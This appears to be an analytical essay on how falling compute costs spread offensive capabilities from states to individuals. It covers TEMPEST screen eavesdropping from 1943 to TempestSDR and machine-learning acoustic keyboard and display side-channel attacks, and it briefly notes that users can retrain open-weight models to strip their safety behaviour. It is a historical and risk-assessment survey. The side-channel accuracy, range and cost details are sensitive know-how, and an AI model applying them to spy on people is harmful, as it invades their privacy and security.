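# How Falling Compute Costs Move Offensive AI Capabilities from States to Individuals

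## What does it mean for a capability to pass from states to individuals?

An offensive capability is the ability to get information from a target, or damage it, without its consent. Examples include tapping a phone, reading an encrypted message and wiping a power company's disks. For most of the twentieth century, governments held nearly all of the technical capabilities, because they required purpose-built machines, large staffs and budgets beyond any private person's means. University researchers and hobbyists later acquired many of these capabilities, and criminals acquired some. People usually call this movement diffusion and explain it by the fact that computing became cheaper.

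That explanation is partly right, but how far depends on what counts as having a capability and who counts as an individual. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, objects that developers who test AI models for misuse often leave the imagined attacker vague, and proposes six attributes to specify: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. On most of these, a ransomware gang with paid staff and a year to work is closer to a small intelligence service than to a teenage amateur, although the gang and the teenager are both non-state attackers. A technique that has reached the gang may therefore still be far beyond the teenager's reach.

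### The vocabulary

Two terms come from older kinds of spying. A side channel is an unintended physical or timing signal, such as radio noise or sound, that reveals what a device is processing. Engineers at Bell Labs came across one in a cipher machine in 1943. A side channel can leak information even when the cipher has no flaws. An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to gain access that the owner did not grant. A person who has found a flaw may still have most of the work of building an exploit left to do.

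Compute is the computing work a task needs and, by extension, the chips and money that supply it. Commodity hardware is equipment anyone can buy or rent without a licence, such as a gaming graphics card or a cloud server. Renting widens access because a machine that costs as much as a house to buy may cost very little to rent for an afternoon.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and it can be unremarkable two years later. Most frontier models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the model on its own servers and customers send requests to it. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a stricter definition that requires the developer to supply the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that splits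 text into units the model can process), a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model.

For an attacker, closed and open-weight models differ mainly in supervision. The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers, tighten the filters or cut someone off. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, no one can recall the copies. As Zhang points out, the developer also loses these controls, and users can retrain the model to remove its safety behaviour.

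An AI model also has two costs. The first is training, the computation that sets the model's weights, which the developer pays for once. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The second is running the model, which takes computation that somebody must pay for with every answer. A person who downloads an open-weight model pays only to run it, so the training cost is a poor guide to who can use the model. The running cost also varies, because developers now get better answers by letting a model work through many intermediate steps before it replies. A hard problem can therefore cost far more than an easy one on the same model.

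Much of the theory of AI diffusion concerns the price of training. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that as this price falls, more actors can reach a given level of performance, and each actor can also reach a higher one. They caution that compute alone does not guarantee a powerful model, because training one is difficult engineering. They also distinguish performance (a score on some technical measure), which rises smoothly, from capability (the problems a model can solve in the world), which may appear abruptly. A falling price for performance is therefore only indirect evidence about capability. People who could never have afforded to train a model can still get the finished one if its weights are released.

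### Four dates and the gaps between them

Four dates mark the passage of a capability from the strongest actors to the weakest:

- First use is the earliest known use by a state or, for AI, by a leading laboratory.
- Public demonstration is the first time someone shows openly that the thing works.
- The packaged tool is the first cheap product or program that lets people use the capability without understanding it.
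- Non-state use is the first documented use by attackers who do not work for a government.

They don't have to come in that order. A university group may publish a technique before there is any sign that a government has used it, and a gang with good programmers may attack before anyone sells a tool.

A diffusion lag is the gap between two of these dates, and the figure means little unless the reader knows which two. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a note from the research institute Epoch AI, Barry finds that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well on Epoch's index of cyber ability as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That lag starts at first use, which here means the date a leading laboratory had a model that good. It ends near the packaged tool, perhaps a little before it, because a downloaded model usually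 needs other software before it can attack anything. The six-to-seven-month figure does not show when criminals used such a model, or whether they did.

### What an attacker must have

An attack takes equipment, computing, skill and access to the target. Equipment is the physical apparatus, such as an antenna. Skill includes general expertise and knowledge of the particular target. Access means being within reach of the target for as long as the attack lasts, for example on the same street or the same network.

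Security evaluators use a similar list. The evaluation manual of the Common Criteria (2022), an international scheme for certifying the security of products, scores an attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment it requires. It counts computing as equipment, so hundreds of linked PCs fall in the same class as a laboratory instrument. For the history of diffusion, it is better to separate computing from other equipment, because computing has its own price history. Time can come off the list because, as the manual notes, expertise, hardware or software may substitute for it. Money is similar, since an attacker spends it to get the other things.

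Cheaper compute lowers the computing requirement directly, but its effect on the skill requirement depends on the tools available. The Common Criteria manual observes that attackers with little expertise can normally make little use of equipment unless other people have built an easy attack tool and distributed it freely. Historically, a skilled person had to write that tool, which could happen decades after the computing became affordable.

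AI may shorten this step, since a model that can write or operate an attack is software that replaces expertise, and its price depends largely on the price of compute. How much expertise it replaces is disputed. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) forecasts "capability packaging", in which criminals buy AI-enhanced services that adapt public exploits and guide them through a break-in. It rejects the idea that every small criminal will become an elite hacker. If the forecast is right, most buyers will acquire a product and very little skill, which matters for prediction because the sellers would set the pace at which the capability spreads.

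Access to a target depends on the kind of attack and hardly at all on the price of compute. The Common Criteria manual notes that a remote attacker can collect timing information over a network, whereas measuring a device's power consumption requires being near it. Access was easy for people breaking into computers over the internet long before AI, but someone listening for stray radio signals still has to get close. So, other things being equal, falling compute prices should spread remote hacking further than close-range eavesdropping.

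A made-up example with round numbers shows how the dates and the requirements fit together. Suppose that in 1980 an intelligence agency learns to recover an office safe's code from the radio noise of its keypad, and that the price of computing halves every two years, roughly the pace Pilz and colleagues give for AI chips between 2006 and 2021.

| Event | Equipment | Computing | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
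| 1980: first use, by the agency | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | Ten specialists | Within 10 metres for a week |
| 2000: public demonstration, by a university | $10,000 | $1,000 | Two specialists | Within 10 metres for a week |
| 2010: packaged tool on open sale | $1,000 | $30 | A day's practice | Within 10 metres for a week |
| 2015: non-state use, by burglars | $1,000 | $5 | A day's practice | Within 10 metres for a week |

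Non-state use came 35 years after first use, but only five years after the packaged tool. Both figures are correct, so a writer could make diffusion look slow or fast by choosing between them. The computing became a thousand times cheaper between 1980 and 2000, but that didn't help any burglars, whereas the program someone wrote in 2010 did.

The Common Criteria scoring brings out the same thing. Assume that the safe's design is public. The agency's attack then earns 19 points for more than six months of work, 8 for needing several kinds of expert, 7 for purpose-built equipment and 4 for the week of access. That makes 38, well into the band the manual calls "beyond high", which begins at 25. The burglars score 1 for a week's work and the same 4 for access, a total of 5, which is in the lowest band. Nearly all that remains of the difficulty is standing near the safe. (The manual concedes that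 its point values have no mathematical proof behind them, so the totals are only a rough guide.)

This comparison counts the effort of inventing the attack for the agency, but only the effort of repeating it for the burglars. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, requires evaluators to rate these separately. "Identification" is the effort of creating and demonstrating an attack, and "exploitation" is the effort of a different attacker who follows the resulting script. If the original attack recovers a master key common to every device of that type, exploitation scores zero points.

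But the script has to reach the other attacker. A footnote in the ENISA document calls full sharing a worst-case assumption, because criminals who attack for profit may not want to help their rivals. A packaged tool needs an author with some motive to sell it or give it away.

### Demonstrated, used and known

A public demonstration shows that a technique can work under the demonstration's conditions. Demonstrators often choose the target, can try again after a failure, and do not risk arrest. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) sets out the case for expecting limited uptake of AI agents by attackers. Real operations require stealth and discipline, and the people running them may be unwilling to depend on a system that is costly and sometimes fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more general "evaluation gap", in which a model's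 performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in practice. Attackers may also have easier methods available.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks* rejects the case for limited uptake. It argues that once automation lowers costs, adoption tends to follow quickly even when the tools are imperfect, as it did with phishing kits, and that an agent that does only part of an attacker's work can still change the economics. This seems a good reason to expect eventual use, but it doesn't establish when that use will begin. That would take evidence of an actual attack, not just a demonstration.

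First use is harder to date, because the people who know about it have reason to keep it secret. Until April 2026, the earliest known digital weapon built to disrupt was Stuxnet, a sabotage program widely attributed to the United States and Israel. That month, the security company SentinelOne described an older one called fast16, which corrupted the results of high-precision calculation software (The Hacker News, 2026). Its file had a creation date of 30 August 2005, at least five years before Stuxnet. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, judges it almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American. According to SecurityWeek, the name fast16 had already appeared in material that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked from the US National Security Agency. The discovery added five years to any lag measured from Stuxnet, although the actual spread of sabotage software had not changed.

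Leading AI laboratories can also keep private the date they first had a capability, since a laboratory may hold a model for some time before outsiders hear of it. In spring 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

AI attacks are also hard to date, because the known date is usually the date of detection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on frontier AI, places the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in September 2025, when Anthropic detected it. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It could notice the campaign because the group was using Anthropic's own model. If the group had run an open-weight model on rented servers, no developer would have been watching. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that AI may make attackers harder to identify,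 since investigators rely on reused code and habits of behaviour that an AI-driven attack need not show. Investigators may then be unable to tell whether an attack counts as state use.

States and criminals may both have started using a capability earlier than the public evidence shows, while a published demonstration has a firm date. The measured lag from first state use to public demonstration is therefore a minimum, and the lag from public demonstration to non-state use is a maximum. The measured lag from first state use to non-state use, which people most want to know, could be too long or too short.

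## How did reading computers from their stray radio signals reach hobbyists?

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals as it works, a side channel that the US Army learned of in 1943. The US National Security Agency (NSA) later gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST, which people now also use for the eavesdropping itself. The public record of how the technique spread is unusually full. Three of its four dates are reasonably firm, and the fourth, the first use by a criminal, is missing.

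### From Bell Labs to the French embassy

Most of what the public knows about the early years comes from the NSA's *TEMPEST*, an internal history that the agency declassified on 29 April 2008, according to the trade magazine Interference Technology. A researcher at Bell Labs was testing a machine that the US Army and Navy used to encipher teletype messages. He noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory spiked every time the machine advanced a step. When he studied the spikes more closely, he found that he could read the original message without breaking the cipher.

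Bell had sold the machine to the military as secure, so it told the Army's Signal Corps about the stray signals. The officers doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) across the road from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text the centre had been processing. The NSA's historian adds that eavesdroppers have rarely matched that speed since.

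The Signal Corps rejected Bell's modified machine as impractical and told commanders to control the ground around their cipher centres. The Army then more or less lost the knowledge after the war, when most of the people involved went back to civilian life and the files were scattered or destroyed. For about seven years nobody seems to have worked on the problem. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered it while experimenting with the same model of machine, and reported reading plain text about a quarter of a mile (400 metres) down the signal line. The NSA and its predecessor then tested all their other cipher machines and found that every one radiated.

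Other governments may have known by then. In 1954 the Soviet Union published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypewriters than for industrial motors, although teletypewriters emitted far less interference. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport, perhaps 100 feet from his cipher centre. It had disappeared by the next day. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that anyone recovered a message.

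The best public account of an actual operation against a foreign government is a memoir by Peter Wright, a former scientist at MI5, the British security service. *Compromising emanations* (Kuhn, 2003) retells it. In 1960 Britain wanted to know France's position on British entry to the European Economic Community, but its codebreakers had failed to break the French diplomatic cipher. MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ tapped the telex cable from the French embassy in London and ran the signal to a room in a nearby hotel. They found the enciphered traffic and a faint second signal, which turned out to be the plain text.

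### Van Eck's television set

Published work mentioned the risk as early as 1966 but gave no technical detail. Sweden was more open about it than most countries. A Swedish technical weekly described the danger in 1982, and in 1984 a government commission helped issue an 18-page booklet warning businesses about it. Elsewhere, specialists outside government assumed that only professionals with very sophisticated equipment could do this kind of eavesdropping.

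Wim van Eck, an engineer at the research laboratory of the Dutch post and telephone company, showed in 1985 that they were wrong. Computer screens of the time drew their picture line by line with an electron beam, as television sets did, so their stray radiation looked much like a television broadcast. It lacked only the timing signal that holds the picture still. Van Eck reported in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that an add-on costing about $15 could supply that signal to a normal television set, and that an amateur could design and build one within a few days. Some people had picked up computer screens without an add-on. The Dutch radio authorities had received several complaints from people whose televisions were showing information from a nearby travel agency.

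With this equipment he got a clear picture at about 50 metres, or about 10 metres if the screen had a metal case. He estimated a range of 1 kilometre with a better antenna and favourable conditions. In February 1985 he repeated the experiment in London with the BBC, using a van with a 10-metre mast, in daylight and in front of many onlookers. "Nobody asked what we were doing," van Eck writes. The building was New Scotland Yard, the London police headquarters, according to Highland (1988), in *The Tempest over Leaking Computers*.

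According to Highland's article, Van Eck checked his parts against an American electronics catalogue and put the add-on at about $75. The television and antenna cost about $150 more. Highland estimated that a primitive home-made unit costing somewhat over $100 would reach only 20 to 40 feet (6 to 12 metres), compared with 50 metres for a professional laboratory, and that its picture would be unsteady.

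Official secrecy continued after the publication. French law prohibited public discussion of the subject, so when van Eck presented his work at a conference in Cannes in March 1985, the organiser kept French citizens out and Highland chaired the session. More than 700 articles appeared in European newspapers within a week. In the United States, the NSA classified a speech that staff of Wang, a large maker of shielded computers, had planned to give in November 1986. The next year, a Washington company cancelled a seminar at the agency's request.

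By then van Eck's paper had been in print for about a year. Highland, who edited the journal that published it, heard from people who wanted to build the device. They were military security officers, police technicians, security specialists and staff at firms that wanted to sell countermeasures. He and van Eck had agreed not to send out circuit diagrams, but several people had built working units by the autumn of 1987. Publication spread the capability quickly, but at first mostly to other professionals.

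### The screens change

By the early 2000s, computer screens were sending out picture data more than ten times as fast as in van Eck's day, and a television receiver takes in too narrow a slice of the radio spectrum to keep up. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, complained that public demonstrations were still mostly repeats of van Eck's experiment, so people learned little from them about current equipment. Kuhn himself used an export-controlled receiver made for TEMPEST testing. It weighed 40 kilograms, and he thought it was too heavy and expensive to be a likely choice for most real attacks. He hoped it would approximate the equipment secret laboratories had owned less than a decade before.

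A private person with a television set could do less in 2003 than in 1985 because the computers being targeted had changed. Falling prices alone therefore don't explain what hobbyists could do.

Kuhn's *Electromagnetic Eavesdropping Risks of Flat-Panel Displays* (2004) showed that computers with flat screens could also be read from their radio signals, though many people had believed the new screens were safe because they use low voltages and have no electron beam. The laptop he tested leaked from the cable that carried the picture to the display, and the display itself gave off nothing significant. He recovered easily readable text from 10 metres away, through two other offices and three plasterboard walls, in a building with over a hundred other computers running. The recording lasted about a sixth of a second. However, he chose the text on the screen himself and used the 40-kilogram receiver.

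Two years later, in the 2006 survey *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, Kuhn wrote that a circuit board for a few hundred euros could now replace signal-processing equipment that had once filled a rack and "cost a fortune". He expected a complete system, with a suitable tuner and antenna, to cost no more than a good notebook computer. He also predicted that easy-to-use eavesdropping programs would eventually be available for anyone to download. His group was building a prototype, so his account was partly a report and partly a forecast.

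### A twenty-dollar radio

The forecast came true, though Kuhn had only partly foreseen how. He had pointed to software-defined radio, in which software does most of the signal processing, but expected the eavesdropper to need a specialised board.

In a conventional receiver, one circuit selects a slice of the radio spectrum and another extracts the sound or picture, both designed for a single purpose. A software-defined radio has much simpler hardware, which shifts a slice of the spectrum to a lower frequency and converts it into a stream of numbers. A program on an ordinary computer does the rest. To make the receiver do something new, somebody has to write a new program, which everyone else can then copy for free.

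Screens suit this approach well because a computer redraws the same picture at least 60 times a second. A program can average many of these copies, which strengthens the picture and cancels much of the noise. This averaging requires only arithmetic, which had become very cheap.

The hardware became cheap almost by accident. On 18 March 2012, Welte's *Using a cheap (USD 20) DVB-T USB stick as SDR receiver* (2012) announced that a fellow developer, Steve Markgraf, had made a USB television stick work as a general-purpose radio. Osmocom's *Rtl-sdr* (2016), the project's own documentation, explains that the chip inside could pass its raw measurements straight to the computer. The chip officially used this function to receive digital and FM radio, but the Linux developer Antti Palosaari noticed that it had wider uses. Before 2012, the nearest comparable receiver cost nearly $200, according to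 the electronics site Hackaday (2019).

Free eavesdropping software followed within two years. Martin Marinov's program TempestSDR turns a screen's stray signals back into a live picture, and the software index Ecosyste.ms dates its public repository to 28 November 2013. In *Deep-TEMPEST*, Fernández, Martínez and colleagues (2024) name TempestSDR as one of two free programs that cheaper software-defined radio made possible.

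### How much of this was cheap computing?

The first fall in cost, in 1985, came from publication and a mass-market product, not from cheap computing. Van Eck's signal went from an antenna to a television screen with no computer in between. The television industry had already made the expensive component cheap, but people had not known that the method would work.

Computing mattered most between the late 1980s and 2006. Kuhn credits Moore's law, the long trend for chips of a given price to hold ever more components, with making the necessary signal processing affordable for amateurs. This seems right, because once computer screens exceeded what a television set could display, eavesdroppers had to process much faster signals, which required a rack of instruments until chips improved.

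The fall from nearly $200 to $20 in 2012 looks different because it happened as soon as a few developers found and published a new use for a part that manufacturers were already making for television viewers. If the price of computing halves every two years, roughly the pace that Pilz and colleagues give for AI chips in that period, a tenfold fall takes between six and seven years. Progress in chipmaking had also made the television chip cheap, so the two causes aren't completely separate, but nobody could have predicted the date from the price of computing.

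The cheap stick also reduces the computing needed. It delivers at most about 2.8 million measurements a second without losses, while Kuhn puts the output of typical computer screens at 20 to 150 million pixels a second. That is one measurement for every 7 to 54 pixels or so. An ordinary computer can easily handle this stream, but much of the picture is missing from it.

### Do hobbyists really have the capability?

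Hobbyists can certainly buy the receiver and download the program. What they get for it is much less than the Cambridge results might suggest.

Testers at the hobbyist site RTL-SDR.com tried the free program on three monitors and described the results in *TempestSDR*. They got clear pictures from an older monitor when the antenna was in the same room. From the next room they still received an image, but it was too blurry to make anything out. A newer monitor gave much weaker signals, but still enough for a picture, and they could find no signal from the third. The cheapest type of receiver produced somewhat blurred pictures, while better receivers made large text legible.

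Lack of skill also remained an obstacle, because the software could replace expertise only for people who were able to run it. The program had been out for some years before the site published a version that worked properly on Windows, and many of the comments under the article are from readers who couldn't get it to start.

| Date | Who | Equipment cost | Distance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
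| 1943 | Bell Labs, in the NSA history | Not published | 24 m, across a street | About 75% of the text |
| 1985 | Van Eck | A television set and antenna, plus about $15 | About 50 m; 10 m for metal cases | Clear picture |
| 1988 | Home-made unit described by Highland | Somewhat over $100 | 6–12 m | Unsteady picture |
| 2004 | Kuhn | Specialist receiver, price not published | 10 m, through three walls | Easily readable text |
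| After 2013 | Hobbyists, in *TempestSDR* | From about $20, plus a computer | Same room | Large text legible with better receivers |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the targets and background noise differ, but nothing in them suggests that the attacker's range has grown. Specialists have kept improving the technique with software-defined radios. In *Improved Video Eavesdropping using Pixel Clock Tracking and Complex-Domain Averaging*, O'Connell and Kuhn turned the emissions of a modern video cable into live video with "low-cost, off-the-shelf equipment". In *Multiband Pixel Colour Classification from HDMI Emissions* (September 2025), Erdeljan and Kuhn presented a way to make text in some colour combinations easier to read, using signals they had recorded at 12 metres. That distance is half the width of Varick Street, and their laboratory had more than twenty years' experience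 of the problem.

An attacker must therefore still get within a few metres or tens of metres of a particular screen, and stay there while the victim displays something worth reading. A government can rent a hotel room next to an embassy. Van Eck's day outside Scotland Yard suggests that a bold private attacker could sometimes get close too, but each new victim requires another trip. For most criminals, breaking in over the internet is the better method. Kuhn made this point in 2003, when he wrote that software attacks were simpler than eavesdropping, which was costly and risked discovery.

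Kuhn also knew of no recent case, criminal or espionage, with clear evidence that someone had exploited stray signals. The literature does contain unconfirmed stories. The designer of a commercial jamming device claimed that a person standing near a cash machine could pick up card data and PINs with fairly simple radio equipment, but nobody had published a detailed description of such an attack when Kuhn wrote. A member of van Eck's audience in Cannes said that West German police had caught a Polish spy with a list of good eavesdropping sites, but that spy, if the story is true, was working for a state. In 2006 Kuhn still found few published cases of an attacker gaining anything, and his two examples were First World War armies listening to field telephones and MI5 eavesdropping on the French embassy.

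Hobbyists can therefore read large text from some screens in the same room, which makes a good demonstration but is of little use for stealing secrets. The evidence does not show that they can reliably read a screen of their choosing through several walls.

### The lags

First use is the awkward date. The Signal Corps saw the technique work in 1943, but against one of its own cipher centres. The earliest described operation against a foreign government is the one in 1960, and it used a tapped cable. Both involved cipher machines, and no public source gives the date on which a state first read a computer screen. The packaged tool is also debatable, since TempestSDR was hard to run for years after its release. With those choices in view, the intervals are:

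| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration to the US Army, 1943 | Public demonstration, 1985 | 42 years |
| Operation against the French embassy, 1960 | Public demonstration, 1985 | 25 years |
| Public demonstration, February 1985 | Packaged tool, November 2013 | Nearly 29 years |
| Twenty-dollar receiver, March 2012 | Packaged tool, November 2013 | 20 months |
| Packaged tool, November 2013 | Non-state use | No confirmed case to date it from |

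The free program came 70 years after the demonstration on Varick Street. The 20 months are probably a better guide to how long this takes once a cheap general-purpose device exists and only the software is missing, although a single case can't establish a rule.

The last row is the hardest to interpret. In 2003, 18 years after van Eck's demonstration, Kuhn found no confirmed recent case. But the cheap receivers and the free program were still about a decade away, so his finding can't show what people have done with them. Such a receiver also sends nothing to the target and leaves no record on the victim's computer, so a careful criminal could have used one years ago without anybody finding out.

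## What did machine learning add to eavesdropping?

The pictures hobbyists got from the free screen-reading program of 2013 were often blurred, and a person still had to interpret them. Researchers have since trained models to do this. Similar models can estimate what somebody typed from the sound of the keys. If models can take over the analyst's job, cheap receivers and microphones become much more useful to people who know nothing about signals.

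### Listening to machines

According to the NSA history, American engineers came across the acoustic side channel in the 1950s while trying to suppress stray radio signals. They found it hard to exploit from outside the room. Even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and the microphone usually spoiled the recording, and long-range microphones needed a clear line to the machine. Inside the room, an ordinary microphone planted to overhear conversation could pick up a cipher machine well enough, and so could a telephone left off the hook. Soundproofing tiles helped the eavesdropper by reducing echoes. Searchers found planted microphones in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow, including more than 40 in the US embassy in Moscow in 1964.

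Peter Wright's memoir, which is also the source for the French embassy operation, describes a British operation of this kind against Egyptian cipher machines in 1956. *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards* (Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad, 2023) cites it as an early example in which British spies used the sounds of Hagelin cipher machines inside the Egyptian embassy.

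The public demonstration on keyboards came 48 years later, in 2004, when Dmitri Asonov and Rakesh Agrawal published the study that later researchers usually cite as the first. They used a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to recognise keys on the bulky plastic keyboards of the time. They also had some success with a cash machine's keypad, a corded telephone and two keys of a laptop.

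Training a model like this takes recordings, each paired with the key or picture that produced it. The model predicts the key or picture from the recording, and a program compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model can estimate what caused a new, noisy signal. Nobody has to work out what makes an E sound different from an R, but to make the pairs, the eavesdropper needs a machine like the target's and has to know what somebody typed or displayed on it.

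At first, simpler statistical models worked better than neural networks. Li Zhuang, Feng Zhou and Doug Tygar showed this in 2005, using one model to turn the sounds into likely letters and another to correct the spelling and grammar. Harrison and colleagues note in their survey that neither this group nor a later one could reproduce the 2004 results with a neural network.

### Ninety-five per cent, on one laptop

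Harrison and colleagues returned to neural networks in 2023, using a newer design that had done well at recognising photographs. They pressed each of the 36 letter and number keys on a single 2021 MacBook Pro 25 times in a row, varying the finger and the pressure, while a phone recorded from 17 centimetres away. They then tested the model on 180 presses it had not trained on. It identified 95% of them, compared with fewer than 3% expected from random guessing. It identified 93% from recordings made with the video-call program Zoom.

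The improvement on older methods was modest. A 2021 attack by Bai, Liu and Song had already identified about 91% of keys using a phone and an earlier kind of classifier. Its accuracy fell to 72% when the typist and keyboard were unfamiliar, a harder test that the 2023 study did not include.

The 95% also comes from very tidy typing that included no words, and the test had an average of only five presses per key. If errors are independent, a model that gets 95% of keys right will recover a whole eight-character password about 66% of the time. That assumes the password has no capital letters, because none of the studies in the survey could pick out the release of the shift key among the sounds of other keys.

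The Zoom figure needs more caution. The only participant in the call was the person typing, and Zoom saved the recording on that person's laptop, so the sound had passed through Zoom's noise suppression but nobody had received it at the other end of a call. The program that split the recording into single keystrokes also kept adjusting itself until it found the correct number of keystrokes, which a real eavesdropper would not know.

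Eavesdropping through video calls matters more than the extra few points of accuracy. The NSA's historian thought acoustic eavesdropping was a threat only where a spy could get a microphone into the room. People who join video calls put one there themselves, so the attacker might not need to go near the victim, which is rare for side-channel eavesdropping.

### Screens that people cannot read

Radio eavesdropping is a clearer case of a model doing something an analyst could not. In *Screen Gleaning* (2021), Liu, Samwel and colleagues recorded the faint signal that travels to a mobile phone's display. They started from the free program TempestSDR, but a human viewer usually could not make out the pictures. A trained model still identified close to 90% of the digits in six-digit security codes like those banks send.

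At 90% accuracy per digit, with independent errors, the model would read slightly more than half of the codes correctly. But it only had to choose among ten digits that always appeared in the same font and position, and it could not have read an ordinary message. The antenna also had to be right beside the phone. In the paper's scenario, the owner has laid the phone face down on a stack of magazines, and the antenna is under the top one. The attacker also needs a sufficiently similar phone and two or three hours to collect examples from it.

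*Deep-TEMPEST*, the 2024 study by Fernández and colleagues, tried to reconstruct whole computer screens from the radio signals that video cables emit. Modern digital cables encode each pixel in a way that obscures the link between the signal and the pixel's brightness, so software designed for older cables produces poor pictures. Text-recognition software misread 92% of the characters in these pictures. The study's best machine-learning model reduced the error rate to 30%. A human reader could probably do better by guessing the remaining letters from context.

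This still required expert analysis. Fernández and colleagues first had to work out mathematically how the cable's encoding shapes the stray signal. They learned from this where in the radio spectrum to listen, and that the existing free programs discarded useful information before displaying a picture. A model trained on the reduced signal misread 44% of characters, compared with 35% for one trained on the full signal.

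The same equations made it possible to simulate recordings on a computer, without any radio. A model trained only on simulations still misread about half of the characters in real recordings. But a model trained first on simulations and then on about 90 real recordings matched one trained on all 882.

The models also did worse in unfamiliar conditions. In one example with a different screen resolution, the error rate was 50%. In simulations, the error rate rose from about 30% to 49% on fonts the model had not trained on, although a little more training on those fonts brought it back down. The researchers also found a defence, which was to add visual noise too faint for the user to notice. This made most of the recovered text illegible.

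Tuch and Ostertág followed up this work in 2025 with *Reconstruction of the image captured by TempestSDR*. They trained models on the ordinary output of the free program TempestSDR and reduced misread characters from 86% to 46%. The result is weaker than in *Deep-TEMPEST*, but they also built the models into TempestSDR, so that a user could clean up the picture with one click. The new feature doesn't help hobbyists who can't get the program to run.

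Their work also shows that a model can make a poor recording more legible, but someone still has to get close enough to obtain it. With standard equipment, they could capture a usable picture only from within about 50 centimetres. They extended this to around 20 metres along a hallway by using a better antenna and filtering, designed for a monitor whose details they already knew, but the pictures were still noisy. Van Eck had managed more than twice that distance in 1985, and De Meulemeester and colleagues had reached 80 metres with professional antennas by 2020.

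### Other people's keyboards

Until recently, most keyboard studies trained and tested their models on the same device, which left out the main difficulty for an eavesdropper in a café, an unfamiliar keyboard. Maurya, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *DECKER*, recorded 53 people typing on 37 laptop keyboards. Four standard models identified 89% to 95% of keys on keyboards they had trained on, but only 48% to 58% on new ones. Each keyboard's casing and switches affect the sound of every key, and the models had largely learned to recognise the keyboard.

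The researchers then trained a model to ignore differences between keyboards as much as possible. It identified 81% of keys on new keyboards. If errors are independent, that raises the chance of recovering a whole eight-character password from about 1% with the best standard model to about 19%. This is the most important advance since 2023 because an attacker may no longer need to own the same model of laptop as the victim.

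Even this test gave the attacker some help. The typist's own browser logged the time of each key press, and the researchers used these times to split the recording into keystrokes. When they shifted the times by up to 30 milliseconds, accuracy fell to about 70%. *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, a master's thesis by Maurya (2026), tested uncut recordings from internet calls. Its new model got 27.5% of characters wrong on unfamiliar keyboards and call conditions, compared with 44% to 54% for the alternatives.

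Other recent work uses language models to correct the errors, as Zhuang's group did with simpler statistics 20 years earlier. Ayati, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable*, reused the 2023 recordings, added artificial noise and strung the key presses into sentences. They scored the results by how closely the word sequences matched the original, with 1 as a perfect match. At medium noise on the phone recordings, OpenAI's GPT-4o raised the score from 0.08 to 0.92. A small open-weight model, which they estimate is 67 times smaller, reached 0.91 after extra training. An eavesdropper therefore wouldn't need access to a leading laboratory's model.

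The noise in that experiment was much simpler than that of a real café, however. The recordings also didn't include the space bar, so the researchers assumed the model would recognise spaces as accurately as letters.

Maurya and colleagues report that GPT-4 raised the share of sentences recovered without any error from 43% to 73%. These figures are hard to interpret. If 19% of key presses were misidentified at random, a 40-character sentence would be recovered without error only about once in 4,000 attempts, so the errors must have been heavily concentrated in certain sentences. The participants also typed a set text that begins with the quick brown fox and the lazy dog, which appears many times in any language model's training data. The password results are more informative. Language models added 8 to 12 percentage points to the recovery of passwords of the kind people invent, but no more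 than 3 points for random ones. A better language model is unlikely to help much more with random passwords, since they have no pattern to exploit.

### Compute, data or publication?

| Study | Examples | Computing reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Two to three hours of collection | About 24 hours on a laptop, or 1 hour with a graphics processor, to train | Close to 90% of digits identified |
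| Harrison and colleagues, 2023 | 900 key presses for each recording method | Not stated | 95% of keys identified by phone, 93% by Zoom |
| Fernández and colleagues, 2024 | About 1,300 real recordings and 2,200 simulated | One gaming graphics card; half a second to read an image, or 15 seconds without the card | 30% of characters misread |
| Tuch and Ostertág, 2025 | Up to 6,800 recordings of 850 images | About half a second to clean an image | 46% of characters misread |
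| Maurya and colleagues, 2026 | 53 people on 37 keyboards | A consumer laptop, to run the model | 81% of keys identified on new keyboards |

The studies that report their computing used amounts a private person could easily afford. Cheap compute mattered earlier. Harrison and colleagues credit the boom in neural networks during the 2010s to better graphics processors and to free software that lets almost anyone run such networks. But by 2021 an ordinary laptop could train the phone-reading model in a day. Halving the price of computing again would have saved that attacker a few hours at most, and would not have provided any recordings from other phones.

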